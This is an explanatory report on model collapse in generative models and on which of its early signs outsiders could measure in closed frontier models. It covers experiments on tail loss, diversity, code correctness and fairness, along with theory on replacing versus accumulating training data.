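# Detecting early model collapse in closed frontier models from outside

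## What is model collapse, and what can outsiders see of a closed model?

Model collapse is the degradation of a generative model caused by training it on the output of earlier models. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from examples to produce new text, images or sound. The damage starts with rare material, such as uncommon facts, minority dialects and unusual ways of answering a question. Average performance may hold steady or even improve at that stage, but if the process continues, the output as a whole gets worse.

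Researchers who train their own small models can watch this happen because they have the training data and can compare each model with the one before it. Almost nobody can do this with the leading commercial models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and outsiders use the models through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. Models offered this way are called closed models. It is unclear how much of early collapse an outsider could detect in one.

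### How model text returns to training

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write as

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

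where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A trained model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over all possible passages. Most of the probability lies on commonplace text. The remainder lies thinly over a vast number of unlikely passages, and this rare part is the tail.

The software generates text by drawing a next token according to the model's probabilities, appending it and repeating. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Text sampled at these values contains fewer unlikely tokens than the model's unadjusted probabilities would produce, which matters if the text later becomes training data.

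The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they prepare the model for use by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often according to what human raters prefer.

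Model output enters this process by two routes, one of them deliberate. Writing and labelling examples by hand is very laborious, so developers increasingly have models generate them. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the same report, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

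The other way AI-generated text gets into training data is through the web, where developers collect much of their pretraining text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and corrected for AI-text detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 27.5 percent on the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent on the most central ones.

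A developer who trains on such a crawl takes in model-written text without knowing which text it is, which is called synthetic contamination. Much of this text will come from other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) singles out this case, in which models can inherit from one another without anyone intending it. The 24 percent figure doesn't estimate the synthetic share of any model's training data, because it counts pages rather than tokens and includes human text that AI only revised, and because developers filter and reweight crawls before training on them.

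### Early and late collapse

The standard definition of model collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which describes a degenerative process in which the data produced by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. A generation is one round of training a model and sampling from it. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the original data distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety.

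Sampling alone can produce the early stage. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words of human text, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. Someone draws 10,000 words from the model and builds the next model by counting the words in that sample. The rare word appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent. If it never appears, the next model gives it probability zero, and no later generation can recover it. For a word that makes up one in every 100, the chance of never appearing in a sample of the same size is around $10^{-44}$.

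Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the main source of collapse. They add that collapse can also come from a model too limited in form to express the true distribution, or from biases in the learning procedure. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out that, in the simple word-counting case, the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

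A neural network does more than count, so none of these figures carries over to a commercial model. The example also assumes replacement, meaning that each new training set discards all earlier data and holds only fresh model output. The alternative is accumulation, in which developers add the output to everything they already had. Xie and Hu write a mixture of human and model text as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t},$$

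with $\mathcal{D}_0$ the distribution of human text, $p_{\theta_t}$ the distribution of the current model and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share in round $t$. Replacement sets $\lambda_t$ to 1. Below that, some human text is always present to resupply the tail, and how far this protects a model depends on the share and on how the developer chooses the data.

### Eight meanings of one term

Some writers use "model collapse" differently from Shumailov and colleagues. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, which fall into three families. Several of these definitions use the term population risk, which means a model's expected error over the whole distribution of real data.

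| Family | Definition | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Error on real data | Catastrophic increase | Population risk rises fast and severely; papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined |
| | Any increase | Population risk is higher than with real data alone |
| | Divergence | Population risk grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | Collapsing variance | Diversity shrinks towards zero |
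| | Lost or merged modes | Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together |
| | Lost tail | The model handles common cases and fails on rare ones |
| | Hallucinated data | The model produces material with no support in the real data |
| Value of more data | Changed scaling law | Performance no longer improves with data at the expected rate |

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found that the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) concluded from the same curve that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

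A single paper can also use more than one meaning of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the distance from the original grows without limit while the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the growing distance to the mean, which drifts at random, rather than to the vanishing tails.

For early detection the definition that matters is the loss of the tail, and the error-based definitions are poor substitutes for it. Alongside population risk, Schaeffer and colleagues define tail risk, the expected error on rare data only. If the tail makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of real text, then

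$$R_{\text{population}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon\,R_{\text{tail}}.$$

A model's average error can fall while its error on rare text rises. Suppose rare text, the tail of the distribution, makes up one percent of the data, and the error is 6 on rare text and 2 on everything else. The average is then 2.04. If the error on rare text worsens by a fifth, to 7.2, while the error on common text improves by one percent, to 1.98, the average falls to about 2.03, and a benchmark that reports averages would show progress. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, similarly concludes that the tail has to be measured. It draws on theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the tail instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly.

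Sceptics also accept the version of model collapse in which the tail is lost. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic scenarios are avoidable, but they expect some real tail data to disappear and leave open how much and how fast.

### Things that resemble model collapse

Mode collapse, the term most easily confused with model collapse, means that a model produces a narrow range of outputs, whatever the cause. The term became common with an earlier type of image generator that produced only a few kinds of picture even when its training set was varied. Repeated training on model output can cause mode collapse, but so can post-training on purely human data, if human raters favour one style of answer and the model learns to give little else.

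Ordinary forgetting happens when new training overwrites old learning. A model trained further on legal documents may get worse at chemistry, even if people wrote every document. Xie and Hu attribute this "catastrophic forgetting" to interference between tasks, and model collapse to a loop between model and data. The distinction is open to dispute, because *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting broadly enough to include degradation from self-generated data. An outsider who notices that a model has lost a fact can't tell from that alone which mechanism removed it.

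A serving fault happens after training. The trained weights may be unchanged, but the software that runs them has a bug, or the provider runs them at lower precision to save money. Users see worse text until the provider repairs the fault, whereas no repair to the servers could restore a collapsed model.

### What is visible and what is hidden

An outsider who studies a closed model has roughly this to work with:

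- Text outputs, as many as the budget and the provider's limits allow. An app gives a less direct view of the model than an API does. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.
- Log-probabilities, on some APIs. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens. Providers that return them usually do so only for the few likeliest candidates, so most of the tail stays out of sight.
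- Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a release, with test results and typically a short account of the training.
- Prices. A sudden cut may hint at a smaller model or cheaper hardware, but it may equally be a commercial decision.
- Version names. Some providers offer snapshots, dated versions that they say will not change, next to general names that they can point to a newer model at any time.

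Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Log-probabilities add a little to it. The documents and the names add only what the developer chooses to disclose.

Outsiders cannot see a closed model's weights, its training data or its data mixture, meaning the proportions of web text, books, code and synthetic material used in training. They also lack most of the developer's internal tests and the intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training that would show when an ability disappeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, and notes that companies sometimes have legitimate trade secrets to protect. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot use some of the most direct tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety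 Research Priorities* (2026) describes methods that attribute a model's behaviour to specific training examples, but an investigator needs those examples to apply them.

### Three separate claims

Someone who says that a closed model is collapsing is making three claims at once:

1. The developer trained the model on synthetic data.
2. The model's outputs have changed, for example by losing rare content.
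3. The synthetic data caused the change.

Each needs its own evidence. Developers use synthetic data because it can improve a model, so proof that they used it does not show that it caused harm. Outputs can narrow for reasons unrelated to synthetic data, as the look-alikes above illustrate. Even if a model was trained on synthetic data and its outputs have narrowed, the narrowing may have another cause.

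An episode at OpenAI shows that outsiders can notice a change in a closed model's outputs without being able to see its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and users noticed. OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", and that a reward signal in reinforcement learning had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. It also found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and it describes a loop in which developers reinforce the habit by reusing model outputs for fine-tuning.

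That model had synthetic training data and a changed output, but this is not early collapse, because nothing in OpenAI's account shows rare content disappearing. The cause of the change is also only partly explained. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the training data, but it does not report how many of the goblin mentions came from the reward and how many from the reused text.

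## Which signs of collapse appear first in experiments?

OpenAI could trace part of the goblin habit because it had the training data and the reward signals. Researchers who study model collapse in the laboratory build the whole training loop themselves. In several of their experiments, outputs became less varied or results on rare cases got worse while general ability still looked sound. But the experiments used different measures and models, so their results can't be combined into one timeline.

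### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest loop uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, whose only parameters are its mean and its variance (a measure of spread). The first curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each round draws 100 values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The next round draws from the new curve.

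The fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, and the values lie closer to that than to the true mean. With $n$ values per generation, the expected variance after $t$ generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} \sigma_0^2.$$

For $n = 100$ this is a loss of one percent per generation, so after ten generations the expected variance is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ times its original value. The effect is small near the middle of the curve. The share of values more than one original standard deviation from the mean falls from about 32 to 29 percent. The share beyond three original standard deviations falls from about 0.27 to 0.16 percent, which makes these rare values roughly 40 percent less common.

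That calculation assumes a fixed mean and uses the expected variance, but any single run is much noisier. By the tenth generation, the variance differs between runs by roughly 45 percent, several times the expected loss, and about one run in three has a larger variance than it started with. The mean also drifts, typically by 0.3 standard deviations, which makes rare values more common on one side and even rarer on the other. An experimenter can reduce this noise by averaging over a thousand runs, but the successive versions of a commercial model amount to only one run.

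Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 under this estimator, because the errors multiply across generations. A variance that rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next ends at $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. With 100 samples per generation, the median run loses about 10 percent of its variance in ten generations.

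Suresh and colleagues found that under maximum likelihood estimation, the standard deviation gets close to zero after roughly $n$ generations, where $n$ is the number of samples in each generation. They conclude that forgetting is slow in the simple distributions they studied when samples are large.

### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens for every block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

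Their yardstick was perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia task before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens, so lower is better. When the later rounds used no original data, Shumailov and colleagues reported a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This reads most naturally as a rise from 20 to 28, but they give 34 for the first fine-tuned model. When they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly.

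Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result fits a different definition of collapse from the ones the paper states. In the 2023 preprint of the same work, perplexity rises at first, then falls back and levels off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, so the error doesn't diverge. In their view, the experiment also shows neither lost tails nor merged clusters. It does show later generations writing text that the original model would never have produced, which counts as collapse only under the "hallucinated data" definition.

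The objection is fair for average perplexity, but Shumailov and colleagues also scored each generation's output with the first model. Over the generations, a growing share of the output consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. We would expect this narrowing in early collapse, and bizarre sequences became more common at the same time. Neither result measures how well the later models handled rare human text, so the loss of the tail is plausible but not shown directly.

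The researchers generated the text with beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations and drops the others, so each round discarded unlikely text by design as well as by chance. The output contained many repeated phrases, so they penalised repetition to check whether it was causing the collapse. The models then chose less likely wording to avoid repeating themselves, the models trained on that text did worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

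### Diversity

In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues ran a similar loop on larger models, mainly Llama2-7B. In each of ten rounds, they had the model continue 1,000 human-written openings, then fine-tuned it on the resulting documents, each of which was half human opening and half model text.

Their first measure is linguistic entropy, which describes how evenly a document spreads its use over the words it contains. One counts how often each distinct token $w$ occurs, divides by the length of the document to get its share $q_w$, and computes

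$$H(d) = -\frac{\sum_{w} q_w \log q_w}{\log |W(d)|},$$

where $|W(d)|$ is the number of distinct tokens. An eight-word text that uses four words twice each scores 1, the maximum. If one of the four words appears five times and the others once each, the score is about 0.77.

Over ten rounds, this entropy fell by 4.7 percent for scientific abstracts, 8.7 percent for Wikipedia text and about 7.5 percent for a mixture of sources. It did not fall when Gambetta and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on human text only, which links the decline to the synthetic data.

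The measure can miss severe collapse. In one sample from the fifth round, the model only repeated the four words "The church is a". Such a text scores a perfect 1 because it uses all four words equally often. Dividing by vocabulary size makes documents comparable, but it also hides when the vocabulary shrinks.

The same team proposes two measures that look at the model's probabilities instead of its text. For each opening, they take the 100 likeliest next tokens and compute the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

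$$G = \frac{1}{mS}\sum_{i<k} |q_i - q_k|, \qquad S = q_1 + \dots + q_m, \quad m = 100.$$

The formula adds up the differences between every pair of the $m$ probabilities and divides by $m$ times their total, $S$. If all 100 tokens are equally likely, $G$ is 0, and if one token has all the probability, it is 0.99. A second measure is the number of "collapsed predictions", openings for which a single token has a probability above 0.99. Both measures rose over the ten rounds. For example, after an abstract that broke off at "In this", the word "paper" was at first only slightly more likely than the alternatives, but by the tenth round it had almost all the probability. Counting collapsed predictions requires only the top token's probability, which is much easier to get from an API than the top 100.

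This experiment's sampling settings also narrowed the output somewhat. The experimenters used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so unlikely words had little chance of reaching the next training set.

Diversity of words, sentence structures and meanings need not decline together. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues measured each separately in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024). According to Gambetta and colleagues, they compared news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories, and found that diversity declined most in the tasks that demand the most creativity. This would make sense if the source text constrains what a model writes in a summary, while in a story the model relies more on its habitual patterns.

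In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to predict the order of the losses from research on how languages change as they pass between generations of learners. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations of 50,000 passages each, restarting every generation from the same base model. As predicted, rare grammatical variants disappeared before common ones, and pragmatic constructions, whose meaning depends on the situation, disappeared before purely syntactic ones.

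They also found that compositionality, by which they mean the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, improved before it got worse. Their score for it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so anyone who compared only the first and third generations would have concluded that the model was getting better. To test whether the early rise came from the model tidying up messy training text, they started again from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score again rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

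### Facts and working code

Text can also stay fluent while its content goes wrong. *SynthSentry* cites this as an established finding about language models in such loops. Shumailov and colleagues print samples from successive generations of a small model. The model trained only on real articles describes an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. In the first generation trained on model output, a passage about church architecture places a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the ninth generation, the same opening leads to a list of jackrabbits by tail colour. Because a model this small gets facts wrong from the start, the samples can't show when the loop began to do damage.

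Gambetta and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They gave each generation the start of a short description and four possible endings, only one of which made sense, and checked whether the model gave the sensible ending the highest probability. After ten rounds, accuracy had fallen about 23 percent from its starting value for the model trained on mixed sources, but only 1.7 percent for the one trained on scientific abstracts. Entropy fell in both cases. Accuracy also fell with human training data, though much less, so part of the loss comes from repeated fine-tuning itself.

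The distinction between form and content is easy to test in code, because a program can run and still give the wrong answer. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on their own programs for five rounds. The scores below give the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests for a task in HumanEval+, a set of Python problems.

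| Model | Start | After five rounds without any filter |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 0.171 | 0.073 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.274 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.372 | 0.043 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.287 | 0.134 |

Song and colleagues then tried filters, including one that accepted only programs that compile. In the fifth round, this filter raised the share of Qwen's accepted training programs that ran from 33.4 percent to 89.8 percent. The model's score still ended at 0.098, which was better than with no filter but far below where it began. An observer who checked only whether the training code ran would have missed most of the damage.

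They also let models review their own work by rating each program as good or bad and keeping the top quarter. For Qwen this gave the best final score of the three, 0.122, but the ratings went up over the rounds while correctness went down. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and $r(x,c)$ is the chance that the reviewer accepts it, the accepted programs follow

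$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\, r(x,c')}.$$

Once the reviewer gives the same rating to every program the model tends to write, $r$ cancels out and $q$ equals $p$, so the filter has no effect. A model's ratings of its own output are therefore a poor early warning of collapse, and ratings from a closely related model presumably are too.

### Bias

Rare cases in human data often involve people who are a minority in some category, such as male nurses. A model that learns more precisely what a typical nurse is like may get worse at recognising other nurses. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 short biographies split evenly across 28 professions.

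In one experiment, researchers first trained a model on human-written biographies. In each of five further rounds, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens and was trained on the results. For each profession, the researchers calculated the share of men and the share of women whose profession the model identified correctly. They squared the difference between the two shares and averaged the squares across professions. This gap is zero when the model does equally well for men and women in every profession. They compared it with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

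Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual indicators of collapse do. In the first synthetic round, the fairness gap rose from 13.18 to 15.84, while MMLU fell only from 42.14 to 41.97. After five rounds, the gap had reached 19.38 and MMLU had fallen to 32.08. When every round restarted from the same checkpoint, the gap rose to 17.51 in the first round and MMLU did not fall.

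The evidence for this order is weaker than it first appears. Training on the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18, about as much as the first synthetic round added in the version without restarts. In the restarted version, the gap fell to 14.15 in the third round and rose back to 18.34 in the fourth, so the swings between rounds are nearly as large as the effect. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples instead of continuing real ones, with no restarts, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.63, roughly what guessing among four answers would achieve, so the low gap at that point did not mean the model was healthy.

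Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity, measured on each round's own training data, improved throughout, from 16.07 to 10.55 in the main experiment. This means that the synthetic biographies had become easier to predict, which is what narrowing would produce.

### SIGMA and collapsebench

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose a measure of how much of the space of possible meanings a model's answers still cover. It works on text alone:

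1. Send the model a fixed set of prompts, with fixed sampling settings, and collect several answers to each.
2. Pass every answer through a separate sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers such that similar texts get similar lists. The encoder never changes. In their experiment each list has $m = 384$ numbers, so each answer is a point in a space with 384 dimensions.
3. Write the answers as vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and combine them into the Gram matrix $G = \sum_j v_j v_j^{\top}$. Its eigenvalues show how far the answers extend in each of 384 independent directions.
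4. Compute $U = \log\det(G + \delta I) - m \log n$, where the small constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithm finite and the last term corrects for the number of answers. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it drops when the answers stop using some directions.
5. Subtract the value of $U$ for the first model. A steady fall below zero indicates that the answers are contracting.

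Gu and colleagues tested this on technical prose over 50 generations, using 1,000 contexts of 64 tokens. $U$ fell by about 151 when they restarted each generation from the original model, and by about 1,537 when they carried the weights forward. The eigenvalues measure squared distances, so averaged over 384 directions, the typical extent per direction shrank to about 82 percent of its starting value in the first case and about 14 percent in the second. In the second case, $U$ declined from the beginning, and much faster from around the 20th generation. They report that the decline started before the outputs looked obviously repetitive.

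A second, more cautious version of the measure gives an upper bound that allows for answers nobody has sampled. On its own, this bound is a poor warning sign. It fell by 142 in the mild case and by only 2.4 in the severe one, which made the badly contracted model look healthier. Gu and colleagues explain that collapse can inflate a few dominant directions, and they treat a large gap between the two versions as a sign of early collapse.

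These results are hard to compare because every group builds its own loop. To make comparison easier, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues are developing collapsebench, a framework described in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. It automates data selection, training and generation from a single configuration, so other researchers can repeat a loop with one setting changed. They used it to test continual pretraining, in which a finished model is trained further on large amounts of text. Accuracy consistently dropped when the share of synthetic data was high, though realistic curation of that data partly reduced the drop. Researchers can use collapsebench to calibrate a test for closed models, but they can't examine those models with it because it requires full control of the training.

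### What each measure requires

| Measure | When it moved | Needed from the model | Needed for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text | Rose early, then levelled off | Log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies | Human text from the original source; first generation's score |
| Likelihood of outputs under the first model | Shifted upwards over the generations | Text | Log-probabilities from the first model |
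| Linguistic entropy | Fell steadily over ten rounds | Text | Earlier answers to the same prompts |
| Gini coefficient | Rose over ten rounds | Log-probabilities of the top 100 tokens | Earlier values for the same prompts |
| Collapsed predictions | Rose over ten rounds | Log-probability of the top token | Earlier values for the same prompts |
| Compositionality | Rose until generation three, then fell | Text | Scores from several earlier generations |
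| Commonsense accuracy | Lower after ten rounds | Log-probabilities of four given endings | Public test; earlier score |
| Gender gap by profession | Rose in the first round, later fell back in one setting | Log-probabilities of two candidate answers | Labelled human biographies; earlier score |
| Correctness of code | Well below the start after five rounds | Text | Programming tasks with tests; earlier score |
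| SIGMA | Fell from the start, faster from about generation 20 | Text | First model's answers, same prompts and encoder |

None of these measures needs the weights, so an outsider could compute several of them for a closed model. Gu and colleagues recommend SIGMA for deployed systems for this reason. But the outsider would also need a starting point for comparison, because every result in the table is a change from a known one (last column). The experimenters knew theirs because they had trained the first model themselves.

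The models are also small, with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained an existing model further on 1,000 to 50,000 short texts per round. Shumailov and colleagues expected the same effects in larger models trained from scratch but decided against testing this because of the carbon emissions. Many of the loops also replaced the earlier data in every round, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that keeping the earlier data avoids collapse.

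An outsider can partly make up for this by saving a closed model's answers today and repeating the prompts on its successors. But a successor may differ in size, architecture and post-training as well as in its data, whereas the experimenters changed one thing at a time. Gambetta and colleagues could attribute the loss of entropy to synthetic text because they had also trained the same model on human text for the same number of rounds. Only a closed model's developer could train such a control.

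## How likely is collapse in today's frontier models?

In many laboratory experiments, researchers discarded the earlier data in every round of training, which commercial developers have no obvious reason to do. Broad degradation therefore looks unlikely in today's frontier models. A slow loss of rare content is harder to rule out, because it can occur even when developers keep their human data, and the usual measures of progress would not show it.

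### Replacement and accumulation

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare replacement and accumulation in linear regression, where they can calculate the error exactly. The task is to predict a number $y$ from $d$ inputs $x$, and the true relation is $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $w^*$ is a list of weights and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ real examples. It then produces $T$ synthetic examples by applying its estimated weights to the same inputs and adding fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After $n$ rounds, the expected squared error (beyond the unavoidable noise) is

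$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \cdot \frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Every round adds new sampling noise. Under replacement, each model carries all the noise from earlier rounds. Under accumulation, the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set at that point, so their noise shifts the estimate by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The $1/i^2$ terms sum to less than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

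The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the third column, an intermediate case, the developer discards all earlier data but generates more synthetic data each round ($i$ times as much in round $i$). The last column assumes that all the added data are real and that $T$ is much larger than $d$.

| Round | Replacement | Growing synthetic set, no real data | Accumulation | Real data only |
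|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the added data don't improve the model. After ten rounds, the model has ten times as many training examples and a larger error than when it started.

The result assumes that the true relation is linear, that the inputs are independent and equally variable, that there are more examples than inputs, and that the developer keeps every real example. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of statistical models. But regression has no rare words or facts to lose, so we can't use its error formula to predict whether a language model will lose them.

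Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with every round when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new data was added to it. The "real" data were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, and such uniform text contains few rare patterns.

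Their image experiment is more informative about rare content. They trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulation, the error rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer appeared. This looks like early collapse, even though every real photograph was still in the training set.

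Developers also can't train on an archive that grows without limit. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each new model on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined gradually, a result between the two extremes.

Synthetic data can prevent collapse even without real data if the number of samples grows fast enough. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for regression and bell curves, collapse occurs unless the data grow sufficiently fast or the developer retains them. If each round of the earlier bell-curve loop drew twice as many values as the last, starting from 100, the expected variance would never fall by more than about 2 percent in total. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that the number of samples must grow even faster when the estimates are biased.

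### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It proves, also for regression, that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can cause collapse, which it defines as larger and larger training sets no longer improving performance.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the examples comes from a synthetic source with slightly wrong weights $w_s$, and the rest comes from the real relation. With unlimited data, the fitted weights settle at the mixture $(1-p)w^* + p\,w_s$. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the remaining error is

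$$E_\infty = p^2 \lVert w_s - w^* \rVert^2.$$

More data can't reduce this error as long as the synthetic share and the source's own error stay the same.

However, the limit can be very low. It is one millionth of the synthetic source's error when $p = 0.001$ and one hundredth when $p = 0.1$. Ordinary estimation error in this setting is roughly $\sigma^2 d/T$. If the noise variance and the source's error both equal 1, a synthetic share of 0.1 percent becomes the main source of error only beyond a million examples per input, while a share of 10 percent does so beyond 100. The theorem shows that gains from more data eventually end, but a model trained on very little synthetic data could work very well long before then.

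The two results differ mainly in what they assume about the synthetic source. In *Strong Model Collapse*, that source stays equally inaccurate however large the new training set becomes. In the accumulation result, each generator learned from the same real examples as its successors, so a larger $T$ makes the synthetic data more accurate too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ask whether error grows without limit over the rounds, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still helps. In the table's accumulation column, error stays bounded, but more data does not help.

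Frontier developers probably face a mixture of these conditions. A web page that a weak model wrote in 2023 fits the pessimistic assumption, because its errors remain for as long as the page stays online. But text that a developer generates with its newest model should improve as the models do, which fits the optimistic assumption.

### How much human data is enough?

Recent theoretical papers give very different answers. The most optimistic is *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which covers exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. When such a model is trained only on its own samples, its average drifts at random until it reaches a state it can't leave, such as a coin that always lands heads. Jangjoo and colleagues show that a single outside data point in each round of training can prevent this, even when the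 number of self-generated points approaches infinity. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in May 2026, and Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that adding one human-made data point can bypass model collapse.

Under this result, a model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model is trained on counts, such as calls per hour, with a true average of 5. According to their formula, with one outside count per round, the model's average keeps fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

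Rare content gets even less protection. In the word-counting example, if one outside word were added per round, a lost word with a frequency of one in 10,000 would return about once every 10,000 rounds, and it would usually disappear again by chance soon afterwards. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes and operate in a very different regime.

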